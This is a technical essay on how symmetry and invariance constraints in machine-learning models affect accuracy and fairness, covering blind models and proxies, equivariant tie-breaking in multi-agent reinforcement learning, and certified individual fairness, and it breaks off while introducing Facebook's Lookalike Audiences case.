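Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, had already proved the special case in which all members of an orbit are equally common. They tested it on pairs of images of three coloured ducks, where a network had to identify which of eight angles the ducks had turned through between the images. In one version, they reversed the correct angle whenever the yellow duck started to the left of the orange one. Their network always gave the same answer when both images were rotated together, although such a rotation can move the yellow duck to the other side of the orange one. Reversal makes no difference to turns of 0° and 180°, which are a quarter of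 the cases. In the other three quarters, half of each orbit has one label and half has the opposite label, so the network's accuracy cannot exceed 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. Its results matched this limit, and an ordinary image network did better.

The minimum error depends on which inputs occur. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a network to read printed digits while ignoring quarter turns and reflections. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so they calculated a maximum accuracy of 90%. The network reached 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network. They suspect that it exceeded the limit because an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. An invariant model can use any such difference to tell the two digits apart. Similarly, if no woman's application matches a man's in every field except sex, the minimum error for a model that ignores sex is zero.

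Many models produce a score or a probability instead of a label, and developers usually measure their error by the squared difference from the correct value. An invariant model gives a single number c to the whole orbit. The average squared error within the orbit is smallest when c is the average of the correct values, weighted by how common each member is, and what remains is the variance of those values. Over all orbits, the floor is therefore

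Σ p(O) × Var(f within O)

where p(O) is the probability that an input falls in orbit O.

For example, suppose an orbit contains women whose correct score is 3 and men whose correct score is 5. If the two groups are equally common, the best single answer is 4 and the floor on average squared error is 1. If men are nine times as common as women, the best answer is 4.8 and the floor drops to 0.36. However, the model is then wrong by 1.8 points for each woman and by only 0.2 for each man, so women account for nine tenths of the squared error despite being a tenth of the orbit.

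For an equivariant model, the calculation first undoes the change on each output and then takes the variance. Suppose two applications arrive in random order, and whichever comes first deserves one extra point. An equivariant list model must give each applicant the same score in both positions. The best it can do is choose the midpoint of the applicant's two correct scores, which leaves a squared error of at least 0.25 for each applicant.

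A classifier may also output a confidence with each prediction. Its expected calibration error is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy at that confidence. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) uses the orbit bounds to set upper and lower limits on this error. In one example, a symmetry forces a classifier to get at least 30% of 20 points wrong. If the classifier assigns every point the same confidence, its calibration error cannot exceed 0.7. Such limits are loose, and they do not make poor calibration inevitable, since a model that is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is always 70%.

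Trained networks that ignore some information are not always well calibrated. Berman and colleagues used artificial data in which points form spirals at two heights, and trained a network that ignored the height. Its calibration error reached 25% when the correct labels often depended on height. They also classified galaxies, whose type does not depend on how the telescope image is rotated. Imposing more of this rotational symmetry raised accuracy but did not reliably improve calibration.

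### What a blind model loses

Let X be the features a blind model receives, A the protected attribute and Y the outcome. Without a fairness constraint, the predictor with the lowest squared error gives each person the average outcome among people with the same inputs. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) starts from this classical result. The best predictor is therefore E[Y|X] for a blind model and E[Y|X, A] for an aware model, which also receives A.

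Each orbit contains the versions of one application that differ only in A. The variance within the orbit is the variance of the aware prediction among people with the same features, so the best blind predictor has an excess squared error of

E[Var(E[Y|X, A] | X)]

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, give the same expression for the cost of dropping any feature from a prediction. With two groups, it becomes easier to read. Let π(x) be the share of people with features x who belong to the second group, and let d(x) be the difference between the two groups' average outcomes at those features. The excess error is then the average over all applicants of

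π(x)(1 − π(x)) d(x)²

A model that ignores the attribute loses no accuracy at a particular x if d(x) = 0, so the attribute adds nothing to the prediction once the features are known, or if π(x) is 0 or 1, so the features already determine the attribute. It loses no accuracy overall if every combination of features that occurs meets one of these conditions.

These situations have very different implications for fairness. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 20% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 have the outcome. An aware model predicts 0.2 for group 1 and 0.6 for group 2. Its average squared error is 0.2, because individual outcomes still vary within each group. We can compare it with three blind models, each of which receives either no features or one proxy that helps predict the outcome only insofar as it helps predict the group.

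With no proxy, the blind model predicts 0.4 for everyone, so the average predictions for the two groups are equal. This is 0.2 away from the aware model's prediction for each group, so the excess squared error is 0.2² = 0.04.

Suppose the proxy matches the group 90% of the time. Among people whose proxy indicates group 1, the average outcome is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24. Among those whose proxy indicates group 2, it is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56. The blind model predicts these two averages, so its average prediction is 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.272 for group 1 and 0.528 for group 2, a gap of 0.256. The excess squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.0144.

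With a perfect proxy, the blind model predicts 0.2 for group 1 and 0.6 for group 2, exactly as the aware model does.

| | No proxy | 90% proxy | Perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.4 | 0.24 or 0.56 | 0.2 or 0.6 |
| Average prediction for group 1 | 0.4 | 0.272 | 0.2 |
| Average prediction for group 2 | 0.4 | 0.528 | 0.6 |
| Gap between groups | 0 | 0.256 | 0.4 |
| Excess squared error | 0.04 | 0.0144 | 0 |
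| Flip test | Passed | Passed | Passed |

In this example, when the proxy is better, ignoring the group loses less accuracy but also removes less of the gap. If the proxy matches the group with probability q, the excess error is 0.16q(1 − q) and the gap is 0.4(2q − 1)². Every 0.1 of the gap that returns through the proxy lowers the excess error by 0.01. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) gives a formula by which removing the gap that remains with the 90% proxy would add at least another 0.0256 to the excess error, bringing the total back to 0.04.

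A developer who drops a protected attribute and finds that accuracy hardly changes cannot conclude that the attribute had no influence, because the remaining features may contain the same information. Training a second model to predict the attribute from those features helps distinguish the two explanations. If the second model is right nearly every time, the model trained without the attribute may be making almost the same predictions as one trained with it.

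The loss can look quite different when measured by decisions. Suppose the company accepts anyone with a predicted probability of at least 0.5. The aware model accepts group 2 and rejects group 1, and it is wrong for 30% of people. Without a proxy, the blind model rejects everyone and is wrong for 40%. With the 90% proxy, it accepts 10% of group 1 and 90% of group 2, and is wrong for 34%. If the company instead required a probability of at least 0.7, all four models would reject everyone, so blindness would have no effect on the decisions.

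### Features that mean different things in different groups

The pattern in the table depends on the proxy carrying no other information. Ignoring the protected attribute can also reduce accuracy more when a feature has a different meaning in each group. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes a bank that must ignore the protected attribute when it decides on loans. At every value of the remaining feature, half of all applicants are good borrowers, although the share differs between groups. If lending is worthwhile only when more than half of applicants are good borrowers, the bank lends to nobody, so good borrowers in both groups get no loans and the bank makes no profit.

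Suppose 90% of people with a certain feature repay in group 1 but only 10% do in group 2, and the rates are reversed for people without it. The groups are equally large, and half of each group has the feature. Knowing only the group or only the feature does not help the bank, because the repayment rate is 50% either way. Knowing both lets the bank predict repayment with 90% accuracy. Ignoring the group did not increase the error before the bank collected the feature, but now it adds 0.16 to the mean squared error.

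Even when the lowest possible error is zero, training may not reach it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues created data in which two interlocking spirals of points lay at different heights and had different labels. A network that received the height could separate the spirals with a flat plane, but a network that ignored it had to learn the winding boundary between them. No point lay directly above another, so the second network could in principle classify every point correctly. It still did worse as the share of such data increased. A blind hiring model could face a similar difficulty if a whole CV reveals an applicant's sex but no single field does.

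Models that estimate a patient's risk of diabetes from age and body mass index, but ignore race and ethnicity, systematically underestimate the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimate it for White patients, according to *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023). *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) found that this miscalibration persisted when the model received further information, including family history.

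The same study estimated that using race and ethnicity had a surprisingly small practical benefit, worth about 1.5% of the cost of a screening per patient, or $1.50 if a screening costs $100. Patients who received the wrong recommendation from the blind model lost relatively little, because a moderate error in estimated risk changes the recommendation only for patients near the threshold, for whom the costs and benefits of screening are almost equal. The same error could matter far more in settings other than screening where a wrong decision is more harmful. An average over all patients can also hide a larger loss in one group.

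### When ignoring a difference improves accuracy

Like averaging over an orbit, building a symmetry into a model can improve accuracy if the correct answer has the same symmetry. An unconstrained model has to learn from a limited number of examples that the difference between symmetric inputs is irrelevant.

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculated the gain exactly for linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of d inputs. Their theorem assumes that the inputs are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and that the true weights respect the symmetry. If the outcomes contain random noise with variance σ² and there are n examples, with n greater than d + 1, then imposing the symmetry on the fitted weights lowers the expected squared error by

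σ²k/(n − d − 1)

Here k is the number of free weights that the symmetry removes. Ignoring one input removes one weight, so k = 1, which is the case closest to a blind model. A model that predicts one number from d scores, regardless of their order, must give every score the same weight. It has one free weight instead of d, so k = d − 1.

Building in a symmetry helps most when training examples are scarce. With ten inputs and 20 examples, the gain is 11% of the noise variance for a model that ignores one input and 100% for a model that ignores the order of its inputs. With 500 examples, the gains shrink to 0.2% and 1.8%, because an unconstrained model can learn the symmetry well enough from that much data.

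By the same reasoning, ignoring an input that does matter can still reduce error when there are few examples. Suppose the input has variance 1 and true weight β. Setting its weight to zero adds β² to the squared error but removes the error from estimating that weight, which averages σ²/(n − d − 1). The constraint therefore helps only while β² is smaller than that average. In the example with no proxy, β² is 0.04 and the noise variance is 0.2, so a model with ten inputs would benefit from the constraint only with fewer than about 16 examples. A company with thousands of past applications should not expect to gain accuracy by dropping an attribute that predicts the outcome.

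More flexible models can gain more from ignoring an attribute. In linear regression, a recorded attribute adds only one weight, but a flexible model might learn a separate rule for each group. With two groups of equal size, it would learn each rule from half the examples, while a blind model would learn one rule from all of them. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved a general version for kernel regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. A correct symmetry with a finite number of changes has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by that number. They also proved that no other method can beat the resulting error rate by more than a constant factor.

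For reordering ten items, the multiplier would be 3,628,800. That figure is a poor guide to practice, because *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) found that the full gain from reordering may appear only slowly as the number of examples grows. A smaller but still very large gain may appear with fewer examples.

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tried to measure directly how much built-in symmetry reduces the data a network needs. The networks classified points in a ring whose labels alternated like petals, in a pattern that looked the same after a rotation of 1/n of a full turn, with n between 1 and 12. Adly counted how many examples each network needed to reach 80% accuracy. In theory, each doubling of n should double the advantage of the network with built-in symmetry, a value of 1 on Adly's scale. The estimate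 was 1.28, but the more cautious interval ran from −0.63 to 1.72, so the experiment does not establish the size of the advantage.

Adly got a clearer result by testing a wrong symmetry. A network that averaged over the same number of rotations, but at the wrong angles, did worse than a network with no constraint. Any benefit therefore came from choosing a symmetry that fit the task rather than from the constraint itself. An ordinary network trained on rotated copies of the examples exactly matched the network with built-in symmetry once Adly also averaged its outputs over the rotations at test time.

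The advantage can persist as the data grow. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) compared networks that predict the forces inside molecules, which obey the same physical laws whichever way they face. The error of the equivariant networks fell faster than that of unconstrained networks as the researchers added data or made the networks larger. However, Berman and colleagues cite several studies in which the benefit of equivariance diminished with very large datasets or heavy augmentation.

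A correct symmetry is particularly useful for inputs unlike those in the training data. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), networks were trained on objects rotated by 0° to 90°. The equivariant network had no advantage on new objects within this range, but a large one on objects in other orientations. A company whose past applicants were nearly all men is in a comparable position. A blind model would apply the rule it learned from men to women, which helps if the rule is correct for both and harms women if it is not.

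Many real symmetries hold only approximately. Wang, Walters and Yu (2022), in *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics*, let a network's normally shared weights differ slightly, with a penalty to keep them close. These networks predicted the motion of simulated smoke and real fluid jets better than both strictly equivariant and unconstrained networks, but their structure no longer guarantees exact symmetry.

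## What happens when identical participants need different roles?

An equivariant model can fail even when it uses all the relevant information, if the task requires identical participants to do different things. For example, two applicants may have identical records when the company has time for only one more interview, or two software agents may meet at a doorway that only one can pass through at a time. Either applicant could get the interview and either agent could go first, but a model that treats them alike cannot select one.

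### Why an equivariant model cannot break a tie

Let g be the swap of two participants, and suppose that it leaves the input x unchanged, so that g·x = x. Then, for any equivariant model f:

g·f(x) = f(g·x), because f is equivariant

f(g·x) = f(x), because g·x = x

Swapping two identical participants leaves the input unchanged, so an equivariant model gives them equal outputs. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, give the general rule that the output of an equivariant function has at least the symmetries of its input.

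The rule also covers symmetries other than swaps. *Multi-Attractor GNNs* (Liu, 2026) describes four identical nodes in a ring, each of which must take one of two colours and differ from both neighbours. There are two valid colourings. Turning the ring by one place leaves it unchanged, so an equivariant network gives all four nodes the same output and produces neither colouring. This limit applies to every equivariant architecture, unlike the Weisfeiler-Leman limit, which applies only to message passing.

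A network that cannot output one of two options alone may output a compromise that is worse than either. Xie and Smidt use the curve U(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 1, whose lowest points are at 1 and −1. The curve is symmetric about x = 0, so a network that respects this symmetry cannot output either point alone. It outputs their average, 0, where the curve has a local peak.

An equivariant list model gives the two applicants equal scores, so the company has to break the tie another way. A lottery would give them equal chances. But if the software sorts applicants by score and leaves tied ones in their original order, the interview goes to whoever was listed first, even though the model was built to ignore that order.

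### Separate coin tosses

In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error to earn a reward. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and developers often train one policy network for a whole team. If the policy gives probabilities instead of a definite action, identical agents receive the same probabilities but may still draw different actions.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how far this helps in what they call the XOR game. Two agents each choose one of two actions, and the team earns 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. If both agents choose the first action with probability α, the expected reward is

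α(1 − α) + (1 − α)α = 2α(1 − α)

With a shared policy, the team earns at most 1/2 on average, which it reaches when each agent chooses the first action with probability α = 1/2. Two agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time, since one can always choose the first action and the other the second.

Agents with a shared policy earn less because they toss separate coins. The game's symmetry alone does not force this loss. If a referee tossed one coin to decide which agent took which action, the team would always earn 1, and each agent would have each role half the time.

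Agents that choose independently succeed less often when there are more roles to fill. Fu and colleagues extend the game to n agents and n actions, and reward the agents only if each chooses a different action. The best shared policy picks each action with equal probability and succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ, which is 22% for three agents and 9% for four.

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a more dramatic result for an even number n of agents with two actions, 0 and 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse. Every other combination earns nothing. If each agent chooses 0 with probability θ, the expected reward is

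2θⁿᐟ²(1 − θ)ⁿᐟ²

The reward is again highest at θ = 1/2, where it is 2/2ⁿ. Separate policies can achieve a reward of 1, so the ratio of the shared policy's best reward to theirs is also 2/2ⁿ. This ratio is 1/2 for two agents, 1/8 for four and about 0.2% for ten.

For more than two agents, however, this reward depends on which agents choose which action. With four agents, the team earns 1 if agents 1 and 2 choose 0 and agents 3 and 4 choose 1, but nothing if agents 1 and 3 choose 0 and agents 2 and 4 choose 1. Swapping agents 2 and 3 changes the reward, so the game itself is not symmetric. Part of the loss arises because the correct action depends on an agent's number, which the shared policy does not use.

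A symmetric version of the game, which rewards any even split, separates this part of the loss from the rest. The table gives the best expected reward for four agents in both versions:

| | Reward names the halves | Reward for any even split |
|---|---|---|
| Shared policy, separate choices | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Random balanced roles | 1/3 | 1 |
| Identity labels | 1 | 1 |

With random balanced roles, one common draw assigns two agents to each action. There are six ways to do this, and the game of Kuba and colleagues rewards two of them, so the team earns 1/3 on average. No method that treats the agents alike can do better, because it must make all six splits equally likely. A common draw raises the reward from 1/8 to 1/3, and only identity labels can raise it further. In the symmetric version, which rewards any even split, the common draw earns the full reward. The shared policy's loss grows much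 more slowly there as agents are added, since ten agents who choose separately still split evenly 25% of the time.

Kuba and colleagues also compared shared and separate policies on two tasks in which agents jointly control a simulated robot. Their algorithm learned worse policies when the agents shared one, and the gap was larger with six agents than with two. Agents that move different joints have different jobs, so these tasks are closer to the case where the reward depends on which agent does what than to a tie between identical agents.

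### When a team benefits from different roles

Many tasks do not need different roles. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) studies agents that divide their effort among tasks. It proves that the curvature of the functions that turn effort into reward determines whether a varied team can earn more reward than a uniform one.

Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, and the team's reward is the sum of the two task scores. If a task's score is the larger of the two efforts spent on it, agents who specialize in different tasks earn 2 as a team, while agents who split their effort identically earn only 1. If the score is the total effort, both teams earn 2. If the score is the smaller of the two efforts, as when a task needs both agents at once, the specialists earn nothing and the uniform team earns 1.

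### Three pursuers and an evader

Grupen and colleagues tested enforced equivariance in a game that rewards specialisation. Three pursuers chase an evader that moves at speed 1.0 and steers away from them by a fixed rule. The pursuers earn 50 points for a capture and lose 0.1 for every step without one. A pursuer faster than the evader can catch it alone, but at speeds of 1.0 or below the pursuers have to work together. Grupen and colleagues lowered the pursuers' speed from 1.2 to 0.4 during 125,000 training episodes, then tested the trained teams at fixed speeds, with 100 episodes for each of five training runs.

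When each pursuer earned points only for its own captures, the pursuers did not learn to coordinate, and their success fell quickly once they were no longer faster than the evader. Pursuers that shared the reward kept capturing the evader even at half its speed. They took different roles, with two herding the evader towards the third. The third made most of the captures, although nothing in the game distinguished it from the other two.

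To measure this imbalance, Grupen and colleagues define team fairness. Let Z be an agent's identity, or any other attribute that should not affect its performance, and let R be the record of which agent earned the reward. The mutual information I(R;Z) measures how much knowing one of these reveals about the other. A team is exactly fair if

I(R;Z) = 0

which means that rewards are statistically independent of identity. This is similar to demographic parity, with each agent as a group of its own.

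The unfairness score is the entropy of an equal split minus the entropy of the actual captures, where entropy measures how evenly the captures are spread among the pursuers. For three pursuers, an equal split has an entropy of 1.58 bits. If one pursuer made 80% of the captures and the others made 10% each, the entropy would be 0.92 bits and the unfairness score 0.66. If one pursuer made every capture, the entropy would be zero and the score 1.58.

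Their method, Fairness through Equivariance or Fair-E, gives all the pursuers the same weights. The proof that it achieves exact team fairness has three steps:

1. Because the pursuers have the same weights, their joint policy is equivariant. If two of them swap positions, they also swap headings.
2. The pursuers are identical in everything that affects performance, so swapped positions and headings lead to swapped movements. If the swapped starting positions are also equally likely, each complete episode is as likely as its swapped version.
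3. An episode in which pursuer 1 makes the capture is therefore as likely as the matching episode in which pursuer 2 does, so rewards are independent of identity.

The result depends on the pursuers being equally capable and on starting positions that don't favor any of them. A pursuer that was faster, or that always started closest to the evader, would probably make more captures under the same equivariant policy. The first step also needs inputs that do not number the pursuers. If the network received the three positions in a fixed order, it could treat pursuer 1's position differently even though all three pursuers used the same weights.

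In the experiment, Fair-E spread the captures evenly at speed 1.0, while the unconstrained team relied mainly on one pursuer. But below speed 0.9, the Fair-E team's capture rate fell much more sharply than the unconstrained team's. Grupen and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of roles. A simple rule that sends every pursuer straight at the evader was also fair, and it also led to few captures at low speeds.

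The tie-breaking argument does not fully explain this drop. The pursuers are almost always in different places, so an equivariant policy could make the nearest one the capturer and have the other two herd. Grupen and colleagues describe Fair-E as making every pursuer choose the same action in a given state. If the state includes the whole team's positions, this is stricter than equivariance. Their result therefore describes what their constrained networks learned, and a different equivariant design might lose fewer captures.

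The softer version, Fair-ER, lets each pursuer keep its own weights but adds a penalty to the training objective. For two pursuers whose headings differ by an angle δ, the penalty is proportional to

1 − cos δ

A weight, λ, sets how strongly Fair-ER promotes fairness. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, the team kept up its captures until the speed fell to 0.7, but was slightly less fair. With λ = 1, it did worse than Fair-E. In general, fairness reduced Fair-ER teams' captures little or not at all down to a speed of 0.8, and increasingly below that. Developers have to find a suitable λ by trial.

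The penalty, too, may be stricter than equivariance. Three pursuers that close in from evenly spaced directions have headings 120° apart. If the penalty compares the headings they actually take, it is 1.5 for each pair, even if swapping two pursuers would swap their headings exactly, as equivariance requires.

### What team fairness guarantees

The theorem guarantees equal chances over many episodes. In a single episode, one pursuer may make the capture while the others make none. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the team does well. If no pursuer ever catches the evader, the reward is always the same and so doesn't depend on identity, which gives the team a perfect fairness score of I(R;Z) = 0.

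Grupen and colleagues saw this effect in their results. Below speed 0.9, the unconstrained team also scored well on fairness, which they attribute to its falling capture rate. The pursuers rewarded individually became less fair between speeds 0.9 and 0.6, because only one of them was still making captures. The others never received a reward and gradually lost the ability to chase. At still lower speeds, all three failed and the fairness score improved again.

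Random assignment could provide the same guarantee without giving up roles. The developers could keep the unconstrained team's three networks and assign one to each pursuer at random before each episode. The pursuers are identical and their starting positions are interchangeable, so the team would capture the evader as often as before. Each pursuer would be equally likely to get the capturer's network, which would make rewards independent of identity.

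Under Fair-E, two pursuers that swap starting positions also swap their prospects in that episode. The lottery lacks this advantage because a pursuer's prospects in an episode also depend on which network it has drawn.

### Shared policies that can still see identity

Shared policies often train better than separate ones, which might suggest that treating agents alike sacrifices little. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, compared the two on ten battle maps from the video game StarCraft II. The shared policy won more often on every map, including MMM2, where it won 90.6% of games and the separate policies won 13.0%.

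However, each agent could see its own identity number. Yu and colleagues mention that a dead agent's observation is all zeros except for this number. One network could therefore learn a different behaviour for each agent, so these results do not measure what is lost by treating agents alike.

Fu and colleagues supply the missing comparison by adding a shared network without identity numbers. The table shows median win rates on four of the maps and the average over all ten:

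| | Shared, with identity | Shared, without identity | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 89.1% | 35.3% | 44.4% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 96.9% | 86.5% | 78.4% |
| Corridor | 100.0% | 92.6% | 82.2% |
| MMM2 | 90.6% | 92.3% | 13.0% |
| Average of ten maps | 94.6% | 81.7% | 64.0% |

Removing the identity numbers lowered the win rate on nine of the ten maps. Even so, the shared network without them beat the separate networks on seven. Much of the benefit of sharing therefore seems to come from training one network on every agent's experience. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: sharing weights can only shrink the set of policies that training has to search. The agents also rarely faced an exact tie, because they differed in position and health even without identity numbers.

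Fu and colleagues also built a game in which two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge and must change places, but only one can cross at a time. Separate networks and a shared network with identity numbers both reached the best possible score of −0.48, while a shared network without identity numbers scored −0.64. In six football scenarios, separate networks did clearly better than a shared network with identity numbers in three, about equally well in two and worse in one. Fu and colleagues recommend always giving the policy some information specific to the agent.

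Many developers already give identical agents identity labels. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a label to each agent's observations so that roles can develop under shared weights. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) does the same for simulated vehicles with identical dynamics, so that they can take distinct actions. Therefore, even when agents are reported to "share a policy", that policy may treat them differently.

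*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compares shared and separate policies for language models trained in roles that the developers assigned in advance. One role searches for information and the other writes answers. A shared policy did slightly better early in training, but separate policies overtook it as the roles became more specialised.

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) found that separate policies learned faster than a shared one in nearly every comparison and usually reached a higher peak, although their lead shrank or reversed where their performance later declined. It attributed the shared policy's slower learning partly to how training weighted the roles. The role that made the final decision wrote much shorter outputs and disproportionately influenced the shared weights. After the researchers corrected for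 length, the shared policy learned almost as fast and reached about the same peak. Conflicting training signals can therefore hinder a shared policy even when the model has no tie to break.

### Breaking the tie while keeping some fairness

Fixed identity labels make any division of roles possible, but the architecture then no longer guarantees fairness between the agents. Goel, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking*, describe the general method. They start with an equivariant network h and give it a fixed extra input v:

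f(x) = h(x, v)

The only symmetries the new model f is guaranteed to keep are those that leave v unchanged. If every agent has a different label, any reordering of the agents changes v, so f may keep none of them. If the labels instead mark one pursuer as the capturer and two as herders, swapping the herders leaves v unchanged. This guarantees fairness between the two herders, but not between them and the capturer.

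Labels also tie the neural network to a fixed number of agents, although they make training much more stable, according to *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026). A policy trained with them cannot be used on a larger or smaller railway network, so the researchers instead gave their agents information about the railway's layout.

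Random labels make fairness hold on average. Suppose the developers draw v afresh for each episode, in such a way that every reordering of the labels is equally likely. For any reordering g, v and g·v then have the same distribution, so

h(g·x, v) has the same distribution as h(g·x, g·v) = g·h(x, v)

Two identical agents therefore have equal chances of each role, even though one may get the better role in a particular episode. If the labels are drawn from a continuous range, two agents almost never draw the same one. If they are whole numbers from 1 to k, drawn independently, two agents tie with probability 1/k.

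Agents that act separately also need to know how their labels compare. In the XOR game, they could agree that the agent with the higher number takes the second action. But if each agent sees only its own number, the team can still earn no more than 1/2, because a private random number is no more useful here than a private coin toss.

Xie and Smidt extend random labels to other symmetries. Their method samples a symmetry-breaking object, such as an arrow that points to one corner of a shape, and gives it to the equivariant network along with the input. The set of possible objects must suit every version of the input. In their example, turning a triangular prism by 180° leaves its symmetries unchanged, but an arrow that pointed to a corner before the turn now points to an edge, so the network would receive a different kind of hint. Xie and Smidt derive the condition that prevents this. If the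 sampling also makes all symmetrically related objects equally likely, fairness holds on average.

A graph network can also give each node random starting values, as Liu's does, and update them until they settle. In one test on triangles with random connection strengths, the network had to select one of the three nodes as the source of a diffusion process. On a triangle absent from the training data, 128 random starts produced three clusters, each near one of the valid answers. Interchangeable nodes have equal chances of being selected if their starting values come from the same distribution. However, Liu's theorem guarantees only that the result will be close to a valid answer with high probability.

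Liu also studied networks in which random starting values do not help, because every update brings any two sets of values closer together and all starts converge to the same result. On a symmetric triangle, such a network must give the three nodes equal values. A valid answer has the form 1, 0, 0, and the nearest set of equal values is 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, at a distance of √(2/3), or about 0.82. Because the final values vary continuously with the connection strengths, the network also fails on nearly symmetric triangles, so differences between participants can be too small to break the tie.

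Agents can also act in sequence, with each one seeing what the earlier agents chose. In the XOR game, the second agent takes the action that the first did not. Fu and colleagues trained such a policy in the four-agent version, where 24 of the 256 possible combinations earn a reward. It learned to produce all 24, whereas separate policies always settled on one. In StarCraft, two marines trained this way took turns attacking, so the enemy kept turning from one to the other and reached neither. A random order of play is fair on average, but a fixed order always gives the same agent the first choice. The method also requires the agents to communicate, and training is slower, especially with many agents.

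Penalties such as the one in Fair-ER make fairness only approximate, and the remaining difference has to be measured. Another approach relaxes the symmetry only where it does not fit. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) trains two models to predict what will happen next, and only one is constrained to follow the symmetry. Where their predictions disagree most, a learned switch replaces the equivariant policy with an unconstrained one. The guarantee then depends on how accurately the switch identifies where the symmetry fails.

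Relaxing the symmetry suits an environment that treats participants differently, such as a pursuit in which one pursuer is slower. It is less suitable when nothing distinguishes the participants. Xie and Smidt point out that if all the symmetrically related answers are equally common in the data, a network with relaxed symmetry cannot learn to favor one, so it still fails to select an answer.

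## Does hiding a protected attribute stop a model from acting on it?

A blind model always passes the flip test. If x stands for everything the model receives about a person, and s for the recorded attribute, then

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every x and every pair of values s₁ and s₂

This is true even for people unlike anyone in the training data, but the equation applies only to people with the same x. A woman who lists netball on her CV must get the same result as a man with the same CV. The equation doesn't limit how differently the model may treat a man who lists rugby instead.

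### Certifying a network that receives the attribute

Some developers train a network on data that include the attribute and then try to prove that it passes the flip test everywhere. Such proofs often fail. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, report that one verification program certified none of 25 trained classifiers. It found violations in 19 and reached no verdict on the other six. Zhang and Sun therefore start from a network that is easy to certify and train it in a way that is meant to preserve the property. Their definition of individual fairness is the equation above, and their method has three steps:

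1. Set every weight to a tiny random value, such as plus or minus e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00005). The verification program then checks the whole input space, which took between 2 and 38 minutes on each of six datasets.
2. During training, replace each person's recorded attribute with a randomised response, a technique from survey research. If the attribute has k possible values, the algorithm keeps the true one with probability eᵞ/(eᵞ + k − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others at random.
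3. Choose γ so that the attribute's effects on the weights cancel out on average.

In the simplest case, the data code women as −1 and men as +1, and training pushes the weight on this number in opposite directions for the two codes. At γ = 0, the algorithm keeps the true value half the time, so both codes are equally likely and the pushes cancel. The network then receives a random value that carries no information about the person's sex.

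The proof concerns the average update. A real update uses a limited number of examples, so the effects may not cancel exactly. Zhang and Sun bound the probability of a large deviation, and the bound shrinks as the number of examples grows. Dropping the attribute, by contrast, gives an exact guarantee.

In tests on nine combinations of dataset and attribute, changing the attribute never altered the new networks' predictions for anyone in the test data. Ordinary networks kept the same prediction for 80% of people on average. When the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam, changing gender left the ordinary network's prediction the same for only 26% of people, yet the new network was only 0.01 percentage points less accurate. Across all nine tests, average accuracy fell from 80.8% to 80.2%. It fell most in predicting reoffending with race as the attribute, from 72.5% to 67.8%. Zhang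 and Sun did not compare their networks with one that was not given the attribute, whose predictions would also have stayed the same, so it is unclear what the more elaborate method adds.

The certificate covers only changes to the recorded attribute. A developer can extend it to several attributes by combining them into one field, with values such as "male and single". It does not cover changes to name, postcode or career history, even if these tend to differ by sex or ethnicity. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) discusses a broader definition of fairness by Dwork and colleagues, which requires similar treatment for similar people. With a suitable measure of similarity, this definition could rule out discrimination by proxy, but Dwork and colleagues gave no method for constructing the measure.

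### Facebook's blind audience tool

Facebook's advertising platform shows that hiding a protected attribute can change little when a system has a lot of other information. In March 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents hide housing ads from members of protected groups. In a March 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed, among other changes, to modify Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds users who resemble the people on an advertiser's list, such as its customers.

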